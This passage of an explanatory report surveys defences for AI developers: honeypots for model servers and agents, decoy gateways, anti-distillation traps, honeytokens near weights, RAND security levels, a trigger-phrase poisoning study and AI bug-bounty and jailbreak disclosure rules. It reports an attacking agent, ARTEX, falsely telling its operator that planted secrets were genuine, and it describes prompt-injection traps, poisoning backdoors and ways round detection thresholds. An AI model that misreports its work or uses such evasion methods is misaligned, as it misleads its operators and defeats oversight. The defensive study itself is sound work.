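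The remaining few per cent of Ollure's traffic is more informative. Visitors at 45 addresses made 3,832 requests to download models. In 55 requests, the sender replaced the model's name with the path to a sensitive file, such as a private login key or the server's password file. Some visitors tried to create models under the names of well-known ones, which could deceive later users. Others tried to install what Elzer and colleagues call "begware", a set of instructions that makes the model ask for a donation in Bitcoin. A few offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently hoping to use it as an agent.

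Elzer and colleagues ran two versions of the decoy Ollure, and the results show why the number of interactions is a poor measure of a decoy's quality. The cruder version, which gave everyone the same answers, received about 203,000 interactions, while the more realistic version, which remembered each visitor, received about 88,000. Almost equal numbers of addresses contacted each version, and much of the difference came from a few visitors who kept repeating the same requests. One address contacted a single server 63,690 times.

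Elzer and colleagues discuss HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón that imitates five services, including the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 20 days at one site, real visitors sent it 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses. HIVE-AI uses a language model to read its logs, so an attacker can put instructions for the model in a request. Yáñez and Tobón therefore put much of their effort into protecting the analysis from prompt injection.

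Wiz, a cloud security company, ran decoy AI infrastructure for 90 days. The first pattern it describes in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* is attacks on MCP servers, which connect agents to databases, code repositories and other tools. Wiz also says attackers might want the proxy servers that pass requests on to several model providers, because one proxy can hold the keys to a company's accounts with all of them.

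These public decoys show defenders which attacks are common, and a company could use the results to decide what to fix first. They don't protect anything, and an attacker who is targeting one AI developer has little reason to visit them. A copy of Ollure on a developer's internal network would be more useful as an alarm. Outside scanners can't reach it there, so even a single request for its list of models would warrant immediate investigation.

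### Decoys at the serving interface

Placing a decoy is harder at the interface customers use to reach a model. Thousands of strangers have a legitimate reason to be there, and an attacker's messages arrive the same way as theirs, so a defender has to decide which requests look hostile before sending anyone to a decoy.

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a gateway that sends suspicious requests to a honeypot and the rest to the real model. A small model converts each request into numbers, and seven even smaller classifiers, one for each type of attack, use them to estimate how risky it is. The gateway also tracks how the risk changes during a conversation, because a patient attacker can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Jin tried two kinds of honeypot. One gives scripted replies without using a model, and the other is a separate model from the same family as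 the real one.

Jin tested the gateway on prepared material rather than live attackers: sample malicious requests, jailbreaks from a public benchmark, scripted floods of traffic, and conversations written by a language model. The gateway caught 92% of the 61 malicious requests in a set of 103, and about one in ten of the requests it flagged was harmless. It typically added 38 milliseconds to each request. When a language model rewrote 40 attacks over several rounds to lower their risk scores, only one got below the threshold.

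In the flooding test, the gateway diverted all 150 hostile requests, along with seven of the 100 harmless ones. The real model's workload fell by 97.8%, from 708,077 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 15,351. Refusing the same requests would have saved about as much. Unlike a refusal, though, a honeypot keeps the attacker from learning that the company has spotted the attack, so the attacker may go on revealing methods.

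A honeypot works only if the attacker can't tell it from the real model. Jin sent 300 harmless requests to the honeypots and had another language model judge whether each reply was equivalent to the real model's. Of the replica's replies that could be judged, 93% were equivalent. This fell to 7.6% when Jin attached a fake credential to every reply as bait, but recovered to 89% when the honeypot offered bait only in response to suspicious requests and worked it into a natural sentence.

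But the gateway would also send some honest customers to the decoy. It initially diverted 30% of a set of legitimate questions about defending computer systems, such as how to strengthen a web firewall. Jin trained an extra classifier to recognise such questions, and the rate fell to 3.3%, or one question out of 30. The selective bait also appeared in the replies to 116 of the 300 harmless requests. HoneyRoute may still be useful as a filter, but it lacks the main advantage of a decoy, which is that harmless people have no reason to touch it.

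### Useless knowledge for a rival's copy

Jin didn't test the gateway against people trying to copy a model through its answers, which is called distillation. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes a decoy that lets the copying continue but wastes the attacker's questions on facts that are true but of little use. A medical model, for example, might lead the attacker towards humoral pathology, the obsolete theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids.

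The defender first prepares 1,500 such facts for each field and links each of them to three others. It then gives every incoming question a suspicion score. Once the score passes 0.6, the model adds a sentence to its answer that mentions one of the useless topics. An attacker's program that chooses its next question from topics in the last answer may ask about it, and the reply will mention more useless topics. With the values that Dai and Dong use, the score is

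0.20 + 0.15 × (length signal) + 0.15 × (keyword signal) + the smaller of 0.35 and 0.7 × (questions asked ÷ total budget).

The length signal is 1 for a question of at least eight tokens, and the keyword signal responds to words such as "define" and "explain". If both are 1, a question scores 0.50 before the last term, which must then exceed 0.10. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 questions would reach that point after about 143 questions.

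Dai and Dong acknowledge that an attacker can delay detection by splitting the questions across separate sessions. In the example above, ten sessions of 100 questions would each end with a score of 0.57 and never set off the trap. The formula also uses the attacker's total budget, which a real company would have to guess.

Dai and Dong tested the trap against an automated copying program that they ran themselves. The program asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between 100 and 2,000 questions and trained a much smaller model on the answers. Across medicine, finance and law, the trap reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average, without making answers to legitimate users less accurate.

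That reduction is small, even under favourable conditions. The trap works best against programs that choose questions based on earlier answers, so an attacker with a prepared list would be less likely to be misled. It also relies on the attacker being limited to few questions. US agencies have accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, and 2,000 questions is tiny by comparison. The method might make a cheap copy slightly worse, but it is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to keep asking.

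### Planted passwords and files

Someone stealing a model's weights from inside the developer's network has to find them, get permission to read them, and copy a very large file elsewhere. A security team can plant honeytokens along this route, such as a fake storage password in a configuration file or a folder named after an unreleased model and filled with random numbers. It could also add a fictitious contractor, with an email address that nobody else knows, to a training dataset held by a supplier. A message to that address would suggest that somebody had taken the data.

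Fake passwords are probably the easiest of these to run, because no employee or program has a reason to log in with one. Fake files cause more false alarms. Backup and indexing programs read whole folders, so an alarm set to go off whenever a fake file is opened could go off every night. The team would have to exempt those programs, and an intruder who took control of one could then read the file unnoticed.

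Honeytokens also depend on the intruder having to search. An engineer who works with the real weights every day knows where they are and has permission to read them, so a fake copy in the next folder would not catch her. A stranger using her stolen account might open several folders before finding the right one. The same arithmetic applies as for decoy machines, with folders in place of servers.

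It is unclear which AI developers, if any, plant decoys like these around their weights and training data. A developer has good reason to keep the locations secret, but it could still announce that it uses decoys. If Bridges and colleagues are right that the possibility of a decoy makes intruders more careful, the announcement alone might slow them down. Elzer and colleagues, Jin, and Dai and Dong all tested decoys for other parts of an AI system, so the case for honeytokens near weights rests mainly on reasoning and on their use in ordinary networks.

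### Decoys for attacking agents

Much of the recent research concerns decoys aimed at LLM agents that carry out attacks. Bridges and colleagues think honeypots run by language models are best suited to these attackers, because scripted bots are too simple to justify the expense and skilled people are hard to fool. A convincing decoy can keep an agent busy for a long time, and the agent's operator pays for every step.

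Two groups started this work independently in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, wanted to know how many internet intruders were already AI agents. They set up fake servers that accepted remote logins, and hid instructions to language models in the servers' welcome message, some files and the output of common commands. One instruction was to enter a particular made-up command before continuing with the task.

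An ordinary attack script can't understand this request and would ignore it. A person could follow it but would need several seconds to read and type. Reworr and Volkov therefore looked for visitors who followed the request and responded quickly. They set the time limit by running their own agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

Reworr and Volkov then opened the servers to real internet traffic for about three months. Out of 8,130,731 attempts to break in, they found eight possible AI agents, about one in a million. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since that visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, but the test would also miss any agent that ignored the hidden instructions. The researchers also point out that attackers with more important targets may behave differently from those who find an exposed server. The result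 shows that few autonomous agents could be identified on such servers at the time, and it is much too old to indicate how common they are now.

The other project was Mantis, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a honeypot that uses prompt injection to make an attacking agent sabotage its own work. In its active mode, Mantis leads the agent to compromise the machine the agent is running on. Pasquini and colleagues now say such methods are not generally applicable, because they amount to hacking the attacker back.

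Both projects relied on prompt injection, which developers increasingly train their models to resist. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for information that the agent must supply to reach its goal. One of their traps is a fake service that offers the access keys to electricity substations. To receive them, the agent must name the model it uses and explain each proposed change in writing. Even if it gives a false name, its wording helps to identify the model.

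The researchers ran the test attackers, which were agents, themselves. Their method identified the correct model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. In a separate test, it identified the correct harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) out of four in 92% of runs. This would help a defender link attacks that use the same software and prepare for it, but it doesn't stop the attack.

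Other researchers try to keep the agent away from the real target. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky's *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) as combining cloaks, honeytokens and traps that exploit agents' biases and limited memory. It also discusses AgentSnare, which builds decoy machines during an attack, and AgentTrap, which puts fake web addresses next to the real one. With AgentSnare in place, attackers did no real damage on 15 benchmark tasks, even with three attempts at each. AgentTrap reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

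AgentSnare and AgentTrap draw the agent to a decoy but leave the vulnerable part of the system reachable, so an agent that abandons the decoy can go back and attack the real target.

### The Gingerbread House experiment

Roh and colleagues wanted a defence that would still protect the real system after an attacker had found a working method. Their defence moves the attacker to an isolated copy of the application, which they call the shadow. Security researchers have proposed similar arrangements since at least 2005, but Roh and colleagues tested theirs against AI agents.

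Before any attack, two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 prepare the decoys. One reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to target. The other uses that list to design fake pages, fake web addresses and honeytokens. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application.

During an attack, a router monitors each visitor using fixed rules, without a language model. It treats a visitor as a suspect if the visitor sends something that looks like an attack or requests many pages that don't exist. It treats a visitor as a confirmed attacker if the visitor uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy, or sends an attack to one of the predicted weak points. From then on, it sends all new requests from that visitor to the shadow, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

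Roh and colleagues compared this static plan with no defence and with an augmented version, which has extra rules for confirming attackers and uses a language model to add new decoys to the shadow during the attack. They gave the attacking agents the address of a web application and told them what counted as success, but not which vulnerability the application contained. They also told the agents to be wary of convenient shortcuts, even when there was no honeypot.

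The two test attackers were AI agents. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which had also planned the defence. The other was ARTEX, an open-source attack program released in July 2026 and run on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX in real intrusions by late August. The first 40 tasks came from CVE-Bench, a collection of real web vulnerabilities, and Roh and colleagues built another 20 that were not used to design the defence.

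| Attacker and tasks | Real system breached, no defence | With static plan | With augmented version | Attack worked only on the shadow (static, augmented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 14, 21 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12, 14 |

The results for ARTEX are impressive, but the zero breach rates are less certain than they look. Each task had only one counted run per form of defence, and nine of the 40 runs with the static plan failed or were invalid. Across the 30 tasks that ARTEX had solved without a defence and that had a valid run with the static plan, the 95% confidence interval for the breach rate reaches 11.6%.

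The last column of the table shows that ARTEX often found an attack that worked, but used it on the shadow. With the static plan, the router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute. A harmless program that browsed the applications never ended up on the shadow in 117 runs. However, it only followed links, whereas real customers also log in, search and upload files.

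ARTEX also gave its operator false information. In 30 of the 120 tasks where it faced a honeypot, it reported a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of those it had found no working attack. In five of the 30, the same report correctly identified something else as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so not all agents have this weakness.

It is less clear how much of the protection came from the decoys. Across the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the static plan, the router confirmed the attacker 28 times for attacking a predicted weak point and 23 times for touching something fake. A firewall could also detect many of the attacks on predicted weak points. Roh and colleagues didn't test a version that blocked visitors once it had confirmed them as attackers, so the study can't show that moving an attacker to a copy is safer than blocking the attacker.

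The decoys were useful when the planning agent overlooked the real weakness. The agent named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. ARTEX had succeeded without a defence in six of the tasks where the agent missed it, and the router caught ARTEX in all six because ARTEX probed other places first. In one of these tasks, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to an address that didn't exist before it opened a decoy. A quieter attacker who went straight to the real vulnerability might have got through.

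The main danger is therefore in the period before the router confirms the attacker. In two of the ARTEX runs with the static plan, several attack requests reached the real system during this period, though none worked. Four of the five breaches by Claude Opus 4.8 were successful attacks on the real system. In the fifth, the application revealed its real secret before the router acted.

Roh and colleagues identify another weakness in how the router recognises a returning visitor. In the experiment, all of the attacker's traffic came through one channel, so the router never had to tell visitors apart. On the internet, an attacker who changed address or opened a new session could start again as an unknown visitor. The shadow's internal components also had different names from those in the real system, and an attacker who could run code in the shadow could see those names. Each ARTEX run against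 the honeypots was limited to 25 minutes, too short to show what an attacker with several weeks would do with such clues.

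## The case that a patient attacker gets past both

A foreign intelligence service can spend years on one target, and sceptics think it could get past both bounties and decoys without anyone noticing.

No single author seems to make this whole argument. Most of it draws on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research institute RAND on how thieves might copy a leading model and what would stop them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. Other parts come from US security agencies' warnings about state intruders who stayed hidden for years. The sceptics draw a stronger conclusion from this evidence than the organisations that gathered it. RAND recommends both bounties and honeypots, and CISA, one of the security agencies, orders federal departments to run disclosure programmes.

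### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by what they can put into a single operation, on a scale of "operational capacity" from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research secrets, uses the same scale.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
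| OC1 | One, with some expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
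| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few top priorities |

Most of the persistent attackers who worry the sceptics belong to OC4 or OC5. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so one could plausibly target a leading AI company.

RAND sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each listing the measures a company would probably need against a given level of attacker. Bounties first appear at SL2, which should stop professional opportunists, and honeypots at SL3, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders. Each level includes all the measures below it, so a company defending itself against states would still have both. But most of the measures RAND adds at SL4 and SL5 are of other kinds, such as isolating the machines that hold the weights. RAND also notes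 that honeypots are controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective". It doesn't say how many experts or why they believe this, so the remark is weak evidence by itself.

### Why there may be no report and no alarm

A bounty can find only what its rules allow outsiders to test. RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that could help an attacker steal model weights. Four categories, with 18 of the methods, cover recruiting or planting employees, getting into buildings, eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, and attacking suppliers. No ordinary bounty would let a stranger try most of these. The count doesn't show how often attackers use each method, though, and suppliers may run their own bounties.

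Some people who find flaws want them to stay open, even where outsiders are allowed to test. RAND found market prices of between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product, for "zero-days", which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. OpenAI's highest bounty is about $172,000 with every bonus. An intelligence service that finds flaws itself doesn't need the market. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly knew about the flaw behind EternalBlue, an attack on Windows, for years before the public did. Chinese hackers obtained another American attack method, EpMe, and used it at least four years before anyone discovered it. A bounty removes such a flaw only if somebody else finds and reports it, and RAND cites a median of five years before an outsider does.

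Reporting a flaw may even help a state carry out attacks. According to RAND, Chinese law requires people who find a zero-day to tell the government before they tell the vendor, and the government has reportedly used such flaws in attacks. Fixes can also come too late. According to Kutscher, attackers start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the vendor releases a patch.

RAND argues that monitoring software and a few layers of defence can be effective against an attacker with a couple of zero-days (secret flaws), but that an attacker with 50 may be able to undermine them. A decoy's alarm also depends on software, so it could fail in the same way.

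Many intruders log in with a real employee's password, so they don't need a flaw in the company's systems. In the breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, the attacker exploited media software on an employee's home computer. A patch had been available for more than two years, but the employee hadn't installed it. The attacker then recorded what the employee typed and used the stolen password to reach sensitive company material. A bounty on LastPass's products would not have covered the employee's home computer.

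Insiders don't have to steal a password. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence, which includes recruiting, planting and deceiving staff, the most important threat to research secrets. RAND points out that a spy who approaches an employee doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign state. If the employee thinks AI is moving too fast, the spy can pose as someone who wants to slow it down. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because she opposed US policy in Central America, spied from inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

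An insider who already knows where the weights are is unlikely to touch a decoy, and some outside intruders don't look around much either. Kutscher describes espionage groups that take over routers and the gateways employees use to connect from home. These devices usually can't run the security software that monitors ordinary computers. The intruders use the devices' own functions to copy passwords and data passing through. They may never need to enter the servers and workstations behind the devices, in which case a decoy among those servers would not raise an alarm.

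The sceptics' strongest scenario is therefore an intruder who logs in with a valid password and goes straight to the right files, by a route that no outsider had permission to test and that contained no decoys. The weakest part of the argument is its claim that such intruders explore little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real operations typically combine several methods. A stranger with a stolen password still has to search for the weights and could touch a decoy on the way, but an informant inside the company would make much of that search unnecessary.

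### How long intruders have stayed hidden

RAND supports its claim that "most APTs persist for years before discovery" by citing a study of zero-days, which concerns how long a flaw stays secret rather than how long an intruder stays in a network. Mandiant's median dwell times for 2025 are much shorter, at 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage, but they exclude undiscovered intrusions. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

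Mandiant attributes the recent rise in the overall median largely to intruders who hide in routers and similar devices. Companies found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. In the rest, they first heard from somebody else, such as the police, a security company or the attacker.

The SolarWinds operation is a well-known example of a long-hidden intrusion. SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. Hackers working for Russian intelligence got into its systems in September 2019, and from March 2020 they hid a backdoor in its official updates. About 18,000 customers installed those updates, but the hackers spied on far fewer of them. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA among the organisations affected. The hackers also forged the digital tokens that prove to Microsoft's cloud services that a user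 has logged in.

FireEye, a security company that owned Mandiant at the time, was one of the victims and discovered the operation in December 2020, about 15 months after it began. During a routine check on a new device, its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to approve an employee's logins, and the employee said the phone belonged to someone else. The discovery did not come from a bounty or a decoy.

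Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has stayed hidden even longer. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that it had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. It used real accounts and administrative tools already installed on the victims' machines, a technique known as "living off the land". A small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned it had been hacked when the FBI called in November 2023. The intruders had been in its network for more than 300 days.

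As far as is publicly known, neither group had to avoid a decoy, so these cases don't show that decoys fail. They are better evidence that a lack of alarms is little assurance that no one has broken in, since some SolarWinds victims with excellent security teams noticed nothing for months.

### Silent compromises peculiar to AI

Some attacks on an AI developer leave its products working exactly as before.

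A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the evidence comes from the copying, which creates an entry in the access log and an unusually large flow of data out of the network. Leading models take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. It suggests letting each approved researcher take only 1 gigabyte of output a month from the protected server. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model.

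The real protection would be smaller, because a compressed copy of a model still works fairly well. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full file, which cuts the time for one account to about eight years. RAND would give such a quota to 50 accounts at most, and an attacker who controlled all 50 would need only two months. Without any limit, the company has to notice the transfer, and a patient thief can spread it over weeks. If the company deletes its logs after 90 days, it eventually loses the evidence too.

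Poisoning training data can be quieter still, because the attacker can publish text online and wait for the developer to collect it, without ever entering the developer's network. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text this takes. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the phrase, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

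If the developer has kept its training data, the poisoned documents are still there as evidence of such an attack, but they are a tiny fraction of the data and the developer may not know what to look for. A bounty hunter would probably have to find the trigger by chance. The experiment has limits, since gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger and the models were much smaller than today's best. It is less clear whether a more harmful backdoor would survive the later training that makes a model safe to release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which poisoned data makes a model reveal its developer's research secrets when triggered. Security staff at AI companies are increasingly worried about this, but the report presents it as an emerging risk.

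Developers also build on software packages, and sometimes models, that other people publish. RAND's examples include a December 2022 attack on a package used by PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. In 2018, somebody added code for stealing Bitcoin to a widely used JavaScript package. The code went unnoticed for nearly two months and was downloaded 8 million times.

A company can detect a tampered package by comparing it with a trusted copy, as RAND recommends. This doesn't help if the package already had a backdoor when the company saved the trusted copy, because the two files will match. An expert can at least read a program's code, but a backdoor in a model may be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

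Outsiders do sometimes find these backdoors. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer noticed that remote logins on a Linux machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and found a backdoor that somebody had planted in a package the login program used. Supporters of "many eyeballs" have this kind of discovery in mind, though he wasn't looking for a bounty.

Copying a model through its answers leaves the most evidence, because every question passes through the developer's systems, but the copying is hard to recognise. If a rival spread 10 million questions over 100 days and 20,000 accounts, each account would ask only five a day, too few for a limit on each account to stop the campaign. RAND recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account, so that the developer can spot a campaign run through many fake customers. OpenAI's Safety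 Bug Bounty pays for reports of ways around its account controls, which might make such campaigns harder, but a rival that has found one has no reason to report it.

### What a quiet year is worth

If a company's decoys raise no alarm for a year, how much safer it should feel depends on how likely an intruder would have been to touch one. The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

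Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies, or 5%, have an intruder. If an intruder trips a decoy 90% of the time, 45 of the 50 companies get an alarm and five don't. The 950 companies without an intruder also get no alarm, so five of the 955 companies with no alarm are compromised, or about 0.5%. If an intruder trips a decoy only 20% of the time, 40 of the 990 companies with no alarm are compromised, or about 4%, which is barely below the original 5%.

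In general, if *p* is the chance of compromise before the year begins and *d* is the chance that an intruder would trip a decoy, the chance that a quiet company is compromised is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Chance that an intruder trips a decoy | Risk after a quiet year, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 17% |
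| 0% | 5% | 20% |

A single value of *d* ignores the fact that some intruders trip decoys far less often than others. Suppose that criminals carry out 40 of the 50 intrusions and trip a decoy 90% of the time, while patient state attackers carry out the other ten and trip one only 10% of the time. After a quiet year, four criminals and nine state attackers remain undetected. The overall risk has fallen from 5% to about 1.3%, mostly because the decoys have ruled out criminals, who are the less dangerous intruders. State attackers now account for about 70% of the remaining intrusions, up from 20%.

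More quiet years don't necessarily make an undetected intruder less likely. An intruder who avoided the decoys in the first year because he recognised them will probably avoid them in the second year as well. A company therefore can't simply repeat the calculation each year and lower its estimate of the risk towards zero.

The same reasoning applies to a bounty that receives no serious reports. The lack of reports is reassuring if hundreds of skilled people have tested the system, but it is almost no evidence of security if nobody capable has looked at the relevant part or the rules forbid testing it. The company can't work out *d* from a lack of alarms or reports. It has to test its defences, for example by hiring a red team.

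### The defenders' reply

Supporters of bounties and decoys can accept most of this argument, because they never meant these measures to work alone. RAND recommends that a company have two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND includes honeypots because no system is completely secure and an early alarm may give the company time to act before the harm becomes irreversible.

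How much a decoy adds depends on the other layers. If three other defences each stop half of the intruders who reach them, one in eight gets through. A decoy that catches 20% of those who remain would lower the figure to one in ten. The gain is modest, but a decoy may be cheap enough to justify it. A bounty might also help by removing the easier flaws. A state attacker would then have to use a more valuable zero-day, which it risks losing if somebody notices the attack.

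Decoys are also among the measures aimed at states. To protect against OC4 attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "canary traps", which are pieces of deliberate misinformation. For example, a company might give each team a slightly different false detail about a project. If one version turned up at a competitor, the company would know which team the leak came from. Unlike a decoy server, this could catch an insider who opens only the files he normally uses.

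The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a company should do first. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is every point where somebody could try to get in. A bounty removes flaws one at a time, but Dowd's argument implies that a company should remove as many places where flaws could occur as possible.

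For weights, this means keeping few copies and giving few people access. At SL3, RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4, hardware would limit how fast data could leave. The experts also strongly favoured confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, but it wasn't yet ready for this use in 2024.

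RAND also recommends more demanding outside testing than a public bounty. At SL3, the company would hire an elite team, pay it enough to attempt complicated attacks, and give it the source code and employees' login details. The team could then test what a malicious employee or someone with a stolen password might do, which most bounty hunters are not allowed to try.

Research secrets are harder to protect because people carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues prioritise compartmentalisation, so that each person knows only what their job requires and no single insider can give away everything.

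Stopping the most capable states would take much more. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed for running models at SL5, with strict separation between systems and links that physically allow data to travel only one way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

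Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the lost productivity.

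## Whether reported flaws are fixed and are the ones attackers use

An outside report prevents a breach only if the company accepts it, engineers can fix the flaw, and an attacker would otherwise have used that flaw. The sceptics mainly doubt the third condition. AI companies have given reasons to doubt the first two, because they refuse certain kinds of report and say some flaws are impossible to fix directly.

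### Which reports AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the published reporting rules of 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, because many businesses that advertise AI barely use it. They searched bounty platforms, search engines, company websites and security.txt, a standard file that lists a website's security contacts. They found 168 policies and tracked changes to them up to August 2025.

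The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that build models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel. Data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, as 68% had no reporting channel. Many other products run on somebody else's model, so a person who finds a flaw may not know which company could fix it.

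Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accept or exclude particular kinds of AI flaw. The counts are small because so few policies mention AI.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
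| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept reports of flaws that give an attacker something specific, such as another customer's data or a copy of the model. They disagree about whether to accept flaws that only make the model produce something it shouldn't. Eight companies excluded some reports because they showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because nobody could reliably reproduce the result.

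Another reason, given in Google's policy, is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This makes sense in conventional security, where the victim is usually another user, but less so when the user wants help with a weapon, because the likely victims are people who have never used the product.

Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent, meaning that they had a reporting channel but had not updated their rules for AI. A silent company may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, doesn't mention them in its policy, but it has fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. A company may also invite reports and then do nothing about them. The study covers what companies promise, so it can't show how often they fix reported flaws.

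In one case from before the current generation of chatbots, Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accept reports of such problems. This doesn't show that bounties cover the wrong security flaws, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and an offensive chatbot answer is more likely to make the news than an unnoticed theft. Discrimination can also happen without an attacker.

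Some of these policies have changed since the study. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among the companies that sent AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

### Confidentiality, grading and an unanswered report

The sharpest recent criticism of these programmes is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. They want better terms for people who do their kind of work, but they have direct experience of reporting jailbreaks.

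They complain first that most developers offer no proper way to report a jailbreak. In August 2026, they found concrete reporting routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties admit only accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who was turned down or refused to sign therefore had no safe way to report a jailbreak that gave help with biological or chemical weapons. Posting such a jailbreak on social media would make it available to the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

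Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to these agreements because they have no end date. Under Anthropic's terms, a participant needs express consent to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Conventional coordinated disclosure usually requires only a few months of silence and lets the researcher warn other affected companies in the meantime. Under the jailbreak agreements, it is unclear whether someone who breaks Claude may tell OpenAI that the same jailbreak works on GPT.

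Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working prompt for weapons advice is dangerous while any model is vulnerable to it, and the answers it produces remain so permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. But they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and inform governments and other developers at any time.

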